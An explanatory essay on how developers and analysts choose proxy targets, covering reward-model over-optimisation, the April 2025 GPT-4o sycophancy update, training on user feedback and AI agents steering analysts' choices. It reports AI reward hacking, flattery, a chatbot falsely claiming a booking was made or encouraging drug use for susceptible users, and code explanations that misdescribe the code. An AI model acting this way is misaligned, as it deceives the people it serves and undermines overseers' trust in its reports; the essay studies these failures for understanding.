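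Even people with technical training can overlook the difference between predicting an outcome and deciding what ought to happen. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) asked 37 graduate students, who had all taken at least one machine learning course, to define prediction tasks in areas such as lending and policing. In a group working on organ transplants, some students described the task as predicting whether a patient would receive a transplant at a particular hospital, while others described it as deciding who should receive one. Past records can supply a target for the first task, but a model trained on them would learn the hospital's existing priorities, including any that the students wanted to change.

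## Does learning the objective from people remove the framing choice?

Hospitals can choose a target from their records, but no record shows how good a chatbot's answer was, so developers train a reward model on people's judgements of its answers. This means no designer has to list everything that matters, but somebody still has to decide whose judgements to collect and what to ask. The reward model is also still a proxy that training can over-optimise.

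### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a prediction of the rater's choice:

*P*(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the rater picks A is about 0.73. If the rater picks B, training lowers A's score relative to B's. After many comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers with higher scores, or they use best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

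Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so when raters compare two bad answers, their choice raises one score above the other but doesn't record that both are bad.

The formula also hides disagreement. Suppose raters pick A over B 70 per cent of the time. They may all lean slightly towards A, or 70 per cent may always want A and the rest always want B. A reward model with no information about the raters learns the same difference in reward between A and B in both cases, log(0.7/0.3) or about 0.85, and training on it will favour A for everyone.

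### The choices that remain

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about their plan to open a café. The chatbot could praise the plan or point out that the rent exceeds the expected income. Which answer scores higher depends on how the developer collects ratings.

The rater could be a paid annotator or the user with the plan. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that feedback from users is free and helps to personalise answers. But users may reward praise. A chatbot also has more information about its user than about an unknown annotator, so training can more easily tailor answers to that user's weaknesses.

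Raters can judge only what they see, and a rater who has just a minute may not compare the rent with the income. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

The wording of the question also affects which answer raters choose. Raters who would choose the praise when asked which answer is more pleasant might choose the warning when asked which is more accurate. A thumbs-up button doesn't specify a question, so each user decides what it means. The timing of the question sets the period over which people judge the answer's usefulness. The owner may like the praise today but wish a year later that they had received the warning.

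Developers must also choose which comparisons to request, because there are infinitely many. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that this choice requires some theory of what people value. For example, to find out whether someone values integrity, a developer would have to ask about cases where honesty conflicts with kindness. A developer who had never thought of integrity as a value would not know to ask about those cases.

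### Where the true score peaks

Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a developer optimises a learned reward too hard. Because asking people for enough ratings would have been expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

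They measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *K*. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-*n* sampling,

*K* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Let *d* be the square root of *K*, and set the starting model's average gold score to 0. The gold score then followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

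where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy model. The slope of this curve is α − 2β*d*. It is positive at first, reaches zero at *d* = α/(2β) and is negative after that. The gold score therefore peaks at a distance of α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). At twice that distance it is back where it started.

The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers generated (*n*) | Distance *d* | Gold score |
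|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | about 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | about 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | about 3 | 0.75 |

With these values, choosing the best of 22,000 answers is no better than choosing the best of six. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the curve was *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more optimisation was possible before the score fell. A language model with five times as many parameters started from a higher score but peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence had only the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

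Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Ordinary random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, the true score would keep rising, on average by half as much as the proxy.

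Updating the proxy with new ratings during training should reduce this problem. If α and β stay the same in each round, splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. The researchers calculated this benefit but did not test it.

The curves show the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. If raters prefer praise for the café, a reward model that fits their labels perfectly will reproduce that preference.

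### What later work found

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Some methods train the language model directly on comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

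*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true score does not always rise and then fall, but can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on which answers the proxy misjudges. A reward model that adds 5 points to every answer's true score is wrong about all of them but still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm.

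Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let *M* be the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and *p* the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward can be at most

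σ √( 2 min{ *K*, log(1 + 2*pM*) } ).

Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit. Only more comparisons can, and they raise it slowly. If the gain were proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40 per cent. In experiments over that range, the best gold score followed this pattern closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy models. The gold labels again came from a model, so the rule describes how well a developer can recover the labels, not how good they are.

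*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model can predict existing labels well and still be unreliable for the answers that optimisation leads to. In one case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more serious failure in a model trained for legal reasoning. Of 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong after training, and only four went from wrong to right. The model's answers contained more citations and legal jargon, and its score for sounding like a lawyer rose from 0.84 to 0.98. On a smaller test, accuracy had already fallen from 50 to 33 per cent between training steps 15 and 45, when *K*, the divergence from the starting model, was still below 0.01. A low *K* therefore does not guarantee safety.

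Most of this evidence comes from fairly small models and from judges that are themselves models. There is less public evidence about learned rewards in the most capable systems of 2026. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which shows that such systems exploit loopholes in tests, but not which part of training caused the behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o shows how much a model's behaviour depends on the choice of feedback. OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

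OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid answer scores 1 on the primary signal and 0.2 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and the ratings 0.3, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.69. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The developer has changed what counts as a good answer by changing only the weights.

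OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings would do well in it. Developers make the same mistake when they test a model of crime on more arrest records. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the answers by something other than users' approval.

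On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI withdrew the whole update, including changes to memory and newer training data, the rollback does not show how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would change how long an answer has to please people, but the target would still be satisfaction. OpenAI later went further and promised to block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the measurements looked good.

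### Training on feedback from users

Williams and colleagues tested training on user feedback alone. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They then trained the model repeatedly on conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. In another setting, users asked a chatbot for help with problems such as drug use, and some rewarded it for encouraging the habit.

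Harmful behaviour appeared even when only 2 per cent of the users in this second setting rewarded it. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions, encouraged them and gave everyone else suitable advice. This follows from maximising average satisfaction, because suitable advice for everyone would please at most 98 per cent of users, while treating the two groups differently could please them all. A developer who looked only at that average would see an improvement.

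The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety data to the training did little to improve the chatbot that discussed drug use, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped making false claims and discouraged the trip instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, including in the experiment with 2 per cent of users.

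The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The researchers also describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't predict how often real feedback would cause such harm. It does show that the harm can arise when only a few users are susceptible, so sensible ratings from most people don't rule it out.

### Engagement and what people say they want

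Social media companies face a similar choice when they rank posts. They can predict which posts people will click on or watch, or ask people which posts they were glad to have seen. Suppose 30 per cent of people who see an angry post click on it and 20 per cent are glad they saw it, while for a friend's news the figures are 10 per cent and 60 per cent. The angry post would rank above the friend's news by clicks but below it by survey answers.

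Edelman and colleagues argue that feeds built for engagement can trap people in compulsive scrolling and erode their deeper goals. A user wants meaningful connection, the feed records engagement, the company reports daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each step loses some of what the user wanted. The argument is plausible, but Edelman and colleagues cite other research on the harm and do not compare an engagement-ranked feed with one that uses stated preferences. Surveys of stated preferences can also mislead, because people who answer them may differ from people who don't, and some may report the tastes they wish they had.

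Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared choices with written statements in a task about risk. They asked 267 people in the United States to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, and then to write instructions for an AI system that would choose for them. The participants then made 13 new choices. The system correctly predicted 74 per cent of these when given a person's earlier choices, and 71 per cent when given the written instructions.

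As few as two earlier choices were as informative as the instructions. People's instructions seem to have been less informative mainly because of how people express themselves, since instructions that an AI system wrote in the same setting worked about as well as the choices. Choices worked better for about half the participants, instructions worked better for a quarter, and both worked equally well for the rest. Participants did no better than chance at picking the more accurate kind of information to give the system.

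This supports using choices when people struggle to explain what they want. However, the researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched a further choice, which favours a method based on choices. By that standard, a system would succeed if it correctly predicted that someone would keep scrolling, even if the person wanted to stop. Lotteries avoid this problem because people have little reason to regret their attitude to a small gamble. The result may not extend to choices people make from habit or under pressure.

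### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Researchers often describe their aim as aligning AI with human values, and then train it on preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 influential papers on the subject. Most of the papers did not define values, and they relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Ahmed and colleagues warn that this can reduce complex, culturally specific ideas to a choice between two options. They also worry that replacing human raters with AI judges will leave people fewer ways to dispute the values in a model. Without a definition of values, it is difficult to say what a method was supposed to measure, although this does not prove that the method works badly.

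Edelman and colleagues make a fuller case against preferences. They mainly object that a preference can reflect almost anything, including a value, a passing mood, an addiction or pressure from other people. Someone who puts a career before relationships makes the same choices whether the reason is ambition or a demanding family.

Preferences also leave out people's reasons. One group may rank free speech above moderation because it helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher because it protects dignity. The two groups could debate these reasons, but a record of their rankings makes the disagreement look like a difference in taste. For the same reason, a preference model can record that a society stopped accepting slavery but cannot represent the change as moral progress.

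Economists and philosophers have tried to correct preferences by excluding choices that people make while addicted or misinformed. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must then decide what counts as addiction or full information, and cannot do so from preferences alone.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" instead. The name comes from philosophy's distinction between thin terms such as "good" and thick ones such as "courageous", which also describe what is good about something. A thick model would represent values in a structured form, along with their justification and social setting. One approach represents a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing. A system with such a model might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues admit that the idea is still mostly theoretical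 and has few implementations.

They also say that their approach doesn't impose any particular vision of a good life. They compare it to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not its message. The comparison is only partly convincing, because their model has to separate real values from tastes, fads and addictions, and they rely on what most people would recognise as a value to do this. The model could therefore misclassify someone's sincere way of life because it looks like an addiction to most people.

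The best defence of using preferences is that a developer who follows people's choices does not have to judge which of their desires deserve respect. People who dislike being overruled have good reason to want that restraint. The developer can also test predictions against what people later choose. The case for preferences is strongest for ordinary choices that people understand and can easily reverse, such as the colour of a chair. It is much weaker when the system being rated can influence the rating, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, because a thumbs-up may then reflect the manipulation.

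### Written principles

Developers can also write down what they want. Examples include OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers by a list of principles. People can read such a document and object to a specific line, which they cannot easily do with the parameters of a reward model. But Edelman and colleagues argue that vague principles fail in new situations and need constant revision. For example, an AI moderator that follows a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority for using a slur they are reclaiming.

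A principle also needs somebody or something to apply it. Developers often turn principles into a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a language model check which ones an answer meets. If criterion *k* has weight *w*ₖ, and *s*ₖ is 1 when the judge accepts the answer on that criterion and 0 otherwise, the reward is

Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with such rewards on medical and scientific questions. Every 20 steps, they had the training judge and a stronger judge grade answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an eight-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72 per cent. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

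Both judges used the same criteria, so the growing gap came from how they applied them. Many rubrics include general criteria such as "well-organized", and a model can learn to satisfy a lenient judge by opening every answer with a neat summary, whatever the answer says. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raised the score. When they dropped about half of the criteria, the average score on the scientific questions late in training was 57.4 per cent instead of 50.4, though it still fell by about 16 points from its peak. The stronger judge was also a language model, so its scores are an imperfect measure of quality.

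Writing down a principle doesn't ensure that training or testing will enforce it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

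## Who chooses the proxy, and can the choice be automated?

Even when a company has written down its principles, its managers and analysts have to work out how to measure them. Passi and Barocas studied this work during six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. They focused on a project in special financing, which is car lending to people with poor credit.

### How teams arrive at a target

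Passi and Barocas found that the problem definition was always open to negotiation, and that people rarely considered ethics explicitly when negotiating it. Under CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted guide to data mining projects, analysts are supposed to learn what the business wants and then convert it into a data mining problem. The guide offers almost no detail on the conversion, which practitioners often call an art. Passi and Barocas argue that teams also adjust the goal to suit the data and methods they have.

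A hypothetical lender illustrates how this can happen. Its managers want to find customers who would benefit from a car loan. The firm has no record of who benefited, so its analysts propose to predict who will repay in full. But the loans run for six years and most are newer than that, so the analysts decide to predict who will default in the first year. Too few customers default that early for a model to learn from, so they end up predicting who will make even one late payment. Each change has a sensible technical reason, and nobody ever decides to stop caring whether the loan helps the customer.

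Who takes part also affects the result. Passi and Barocas note that practical guides describe this stage as a conversation between the managers who set the goals, the technologists who look after the data and the analysts who will use it. That list leaves out borrowers, who might have pointed out that the lender's final target counts a customer who skips meals to pay on time as a success.

Passi and Barocas also discuss financial-aid leveraging, in which American universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university could give one poor student $20,000 to cover a year's tuition, or give four richer students $5,000 each. If the four would otherwise have gone elsewhere, each pays the remaining $15,000 a year, and the university takes in $240,000 over four years. The practice has increased support for wealthier applicants at the expense of equally qualified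 poorer ones.

Critics disagree about what went wrong here. Danielson thinks data mining itself increasingly shapes how universities recruit, and so threatens equality and merit. Cook, discussing a similar thought experiment, blames the question, because a university that looked for the most diverse class with a given graduation rate would have got a different answer. Passi and Barocas reply that both critics overlook the intermediate work in which staff decide what counts as a good student and how to weigh quality against cost and diversity.

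Their reply fits the invented lender, whose managers started with a decent goal and lost it through small adjustments, better than it fits financial-aid leveraging. A university that mainly wants revenue would do more harm with a target that matched that goal more closely, so Cook is right to look at the objective first.

### Faster tools and easy targets

Teams usually try only a few targets, because building and testing a model for each one takes time. Software can now automate much of that work. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) tested whether this automation helps people choose better proxies.

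The problem involves two functions. Let *Y*\* be the construct, such as whether a patient has long COVID, and let *U* be the recorded outcomes, such as diagnosis codes and survey answers. The analyst builds a proxy *Y* = *g*(*U*), and a model *f* then predicts *Y* from other information *X*. Data can show how well *f* predicts the proxy, but not how well *g* captures the construct, because nobody recorded *Y*\*. A program that searches for the best target therefore gets automatic feedback only on *f*, and a person has to judge *g*.

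Ignoring *f* would be a mistake, however, because giving up some relevance for accuracy can be the right decision. Doctors would like to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, twelve hours before it begins, but the signs are often too faint that early. A reliable warning three or six hours ahead may save more patients than an unreliable one at twelve.

Guo and colleagues asked 48 participants to choose proxy targets using a system that tested candidates quickly. The system could recommend targets by relevance, by model performance or by both. The third strategy used a Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Some invented scores for long COVID show how the strategies differ.

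| Candidate target | Relevance | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms reported in a survey after three months | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Diagnosis code for long COVID | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Diagnosis code for fatigue | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Any visit to a doctor in the next year | 0.2 | 0.90 |

Ranking by relevance puts the survey first, and ranking by performance puts visits to a doctor first. The Pareto front contains every candidate except the fatigue code, which the long COVID code beats on both measures. The front includes visits to a doctor, but anyone considering that target can see its low relevance.

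Quick testing made participants' search significantly more efficient and let them explore more candidates. It also tended to strengthen what Guo and colleagues call performance bias, which is choosing targets that models predict well even when those targets don't match the goal. Participants chose better-aligned targets when the system recommended targets by relevance or showed the Pareto front, but recommending by performance led to misaligned choices.

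Leaving participants to explore without recommendations had the same effect, which is more worrying. Even if a tool doesn't promote easy targets, it may draw people towards them by displaying an accuracy score with no comparable measure of relevance. The health-cost algorithm would have scored well on such a display because it predicted its target accurately.

Showing a relevance score seems sensible, and the experiment supports it, but someone or something has to produce the score, and the recorded outcomes can't be used to check whether it is right. For example, a researcher who thinks long COVID is under-diagnosed would give the diagnosis code a score much lower than the 0.7 in the table. A hospital that relied on the score without knowing who had set it would still be handing over the choice of proxy.

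### How past decisions change the record

A target can match the goal closely and still mislead if earlier decisions affected the recorded outcomes. Suppose a child-welfare hotline has received 100 similar calls, each about a different family. Staff sent help to 80 of the families, and 8 of those (10 per cent) had another call within six months. Staff did nothing for the other 20, and 10 of those (50 per cent) had another call. A model trained on this record will put the risk of another call at 18 per cent.

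But the staff need to know what would happen if they did nothing. If the two sets of families are comparable, the answer is 50 per cent.

This error can make the model rank two groups of families in the wrong order. Suppose staff have never sent help for a second kind of call, and 25 per cent of those families call again. The model ranks them above the first group, whose predicted risk is 18 per cent, although without help the first group would be twice as likely as the second to call again. A hotline that followed the model would take help away from the families it had been helping most effectively.

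In symbols, let *T* be 1 if the family received help and 0 if it did not, and let *Y*(0) be the outcome the family would have had without help. An ordinary model estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average recorded outcome for families with features *X*. The hotline needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], and nobody can observe *Y*(0) for a family that received help. If the staff's decision tells us nothing more about *Y*(0) once we know *X*, then

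E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0],

and developers can simply train the model on families that received no help. They can also give each of these families a weight of one divided by its chance of receiving no help. Here the chance is 0.2, so each family counts five times, and the 10 repeat calls become 50 out of 100. A third method trains on everyone, includes *T* as an input and sets it to 0 when making predictions.

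All of these methods depend on the families being comparable. But the staff may have heard something alarming in the callers' voices and sent help to the families in most danger. If 70 per cent of the 80 families they helped would have had another call without that help, the true risk is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 per cent, and the corrected model still underestimates it. The methods also need some families that received no help. If staff always send help when a caller reports a certain kind of injury, the risk of doing nothing in those cases cannot be estimated from the record.

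### Whether language models notice the problem

Many analysts now ask language models to write this kind of code. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Jennifer Zhang and Amanda Coston examined whether the models correct for past decisions without being told to. They chose this problem partly because it has a definite remedy. Poor proxies often have no such remedy, so correcting for past decisions is one of the easier parts of framing to automate.

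Zhang and Coston tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each request described a prediction task and its data, included ten sample rows and asked for Python code. The tasks concerned repeat calls to a child-welfare hotline, the medical costs of patients who might join a care programme, and the earnings of people who might join a job-training scheme. For each task, the right target was the outcome without the intervention.

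The request had seven versions. One gave no hint of the problem. Three explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, with varying detail about the target. The fifth defined the target formally and stated the assumption that makes the groups comparable. The sixth told the model to train on untreated cases, and the last combined the formal definition, the assumption and the procedure. Each model answered every version 30 times for each data set, for a total of 9,240 responses. The table gives the share of responses whose code used an acceptable method.

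| Information in the request | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Earlier | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No hint | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description, target left implicit | Earlier | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description, target left implicit | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Earlier | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

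The averages for newer models combine very different results. Without a hint, Claude Opus 5.5 used an acceptable method in 24 of its 30 child-welfare responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, while the other three models did so in only 3 of their 90 combined. Both Claude models succeeded every time on the employment task. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had seen the employment data in training, because researchers who study cause and effect have used it for decades. If so, the 78 per cent partly reflects the models' familiarity with the data.

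In the healthcare data, only about 0.9 per cent of patients had joined the programme, so ignoring the programme's effect would barely change most cost predictions. It could still matter for the sickest patients, whom such programmes try to enrol. The child-welfare result is more serious because screening decisions affect many more families.

The most encouraging finding is that the newer models produced suitable code almost every time when given the plain description. The description contained no statistical notation, so a hotline worker who knows that help prevents repeat calls could have written it. But the worker would have to realise that the model needs this fact, and an analyst who has never come across the problem has no reason to mention it.

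### Explanations that don't match the code

Newer models often described the problem without solving it. When the request gave no hint, this happened in 57 per cent of their child-welfare responses, 40 per cent of their healthcare responses and 14 per cent of their employment responses. Many of these responses included a warning. In 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases, the explanation made clear that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without intervention.

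A warning like this helps an analyst who reads it and knows how to change the code, but it doesn't help a hotline worker who later sees only a list of families ranked by risk, because the warning doesn't change the ranking.

Some explanations described the code incorrectly. In one child-welfare response, the code trained a model on both families who had received help and families who had not, but according to the explanation, the model ranked families by their risk if the hotline did not intervene. Across the three plain-language versions of the request, misleading claims of this general kind appeared in 8.1 per cent of responses from earlier models and about 0.15 per cent from newer ones. Zhang and Coston did not test whether such claims fool analysts.

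Even correct code often came without the assumption it depends on. When the request was to train on untreated cases, an assumption appeared in only 2.4 per cent of the suitable responses from earlier models and 21 per cent of those from newer ones. An analyst who copied the procedure could easily fail to ask what staff had heard in callers' voices.

Zhang and Coston recommend that analysts specify the target, the past decision, the training population and the assumptions in the request. Analysts should then check which columns and records the code uses, rather than rely on the explanation. This is good advice, though nobody has tested it in real workplaces. Another language model did most of the scoring in the study. In the main check on newer models, its scoring of the code matched an author's in 104 of 105 responses.

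The task also did not test the choice of proxy. In the healthcare setting, a response could get full marks for predicting what a patient would cost without the programme, although cost is a poor measure of need. Earlier models refused 44 child-welfare requests, some on ethical grounds, but 43 of those refusals came from a single OpenAI model. An organisation that relied on a model to raise such concerns would get very different results depending on the product.

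### Advice that analysts adopt as their own

People usually assume that an AI agent writes the code and gives advice while the expert decides what to measure, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom*. They asked 50 analysts with experience in causal inference to use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative.

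The analysts had to make four choices, each between two reasonable options: how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to include and how to weight the data. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour each time, without the analysts' knowledge. The agent had to make the best honest case for its option. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, it also had to give up its position if the evidence pointed the other way.

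The choice of measure could decide the result. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the options as crop yield per hectare and yield per dollar of operating cost. Suppose the programme's advice leads a farm to spend 20 per cent more and harvest 10 per cent more from the same land. Yield per hectare rises by 10 per cent, but yield per dollar falls by about 8 per cent (1.10/1.20 ≈ 0.92). The threshold for success in the analysts' task was a gain of 3 to 4 per cent, so the programme would succeed only if judged by yield per hectare. Farmers might prefer that measure if they are short of land, or yield per dollar if they are short of money.

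Analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. If the agents had had no influence, the coin flips would have produced about 50 per cent. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Agreement was highest for the productivity measure, at 92 per cent. Obozrevatel reports 90 per cent for the weighting, 82 for the method of comparison and 81 for which farms to include.

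Some analysts had already taken a side before the agent argued for one, and they still often followed it. They switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed.

When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory doesn't explain this. An auditor who interviewed them would have heard coherent reasons for the choice of measure and would probably have concluded that the analysts had made it themselves.

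The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a *p*-value of 0.069 in the main analysis, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and 0.037 without adjusting for participants' characteristics. Both values come from one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the expected direction and so reach significance more easily.

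By that stage, however, the analysts had a threshold and a numerical result that the earlier choices had helped to produce. In an exploratory analysis, the options the agents had favoured were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the programme, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent can therefore greatly influence a decision through the choice of measure, even if people resist its advice on the decision itself.

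### How far the trial supports worries about deference

TecnoAndroid points out that all the options were defensible, so an analyst who accepted a good argument for one of them made no mistake. This is a fair objection to describing the result as a surrender of judgement. The researchers also made the agents argue for one side, which everyday assistants may do less strongly. The trial covered only one task about a fictional organisation, where a poor choice would hurt nobody.

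The objection has less force when we look across many projects. Analysts who work alone will disagree about whether to measure yield per hectare or yield per dollar, and their disagreement warns readers that the result depends on the measure. If they all use the same agent and it usually picks the same measure, most of their reports will agree. Readers may then take the agreement as evidence about the programme when it comes from the agent's choice of measure.

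People can also follow advice that is plainly wrong. TecnoAndroid describes experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could say they didn't know. The AI suggestions were deliberately false. People who saw them were much less likely to admit ignorance, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence almost doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. The results may not carry over to experts, because the questions were factual and didn't involve professional choices, but they weaken the assumption that people follow AI only when its argument is sound.

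Working with an agent may still have had benefits. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that another 11 analysts chose to work without one. They took a median of 90 minutes and 6 of them made serious methodological errors, compared with 65 minutes and 3 of the 50 analysts who had an agent. The comparison is weak because the 11 had less experience on average. Still, it suggests that firms will keep using agents partly because help with the technical work is valuable even when it comes with unwanted influence over the choice of measure.

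### When AI analysts work alone

Removing the human analyst does not produce one neutral answer. Zhang and Coston describe a 2026 study by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, who gave autonomous AI analysts the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate. The analysts still reached different estimates and conclusions. Using a different model, or telling the same model to adopt a different persona, changed how often each conclusion appeared, even among analyses that had passed a check of their methods.

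Zhang and Coston also mention Rewolinski and colleagues, who tested whether agents' conclusions hold up when the data, its description or the prompt changes. Zhang and Coston think this research as a whole shows that AI analyses are sensitive to the wording of a request.

Human teams also disagree when they analyse the same data, so we should expect some variation. But AI systems make it easy to repeat an analysis and search for a preferred answer. Suppose that 30 per cent of an agent's acceptable analyses support a policy. An official who runs the agent five times, independently, has a 1 − 0.7⁵ or 83 per cent chance of getting at least one that does. A reviewer who checked only that analysis's method would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, they would need to see every run, along with the model, persona and prompt behind it.

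In these experiments, Bertran and colleagues had already fixed the quantity to estimate. An agent that also chose the outcome measure would have another way to reach different conclusions, and nobody could tell from the data which measure was right.

### What an organisation can delegate

Once people have fixed the target, the training population and the assumptions, current models can usually write suitable code, and it is reasonable to delegate that work if somebody checks the code itself. Delegating the earlier decisions is riskier, because test results may look normal even when those decisions are wrong.

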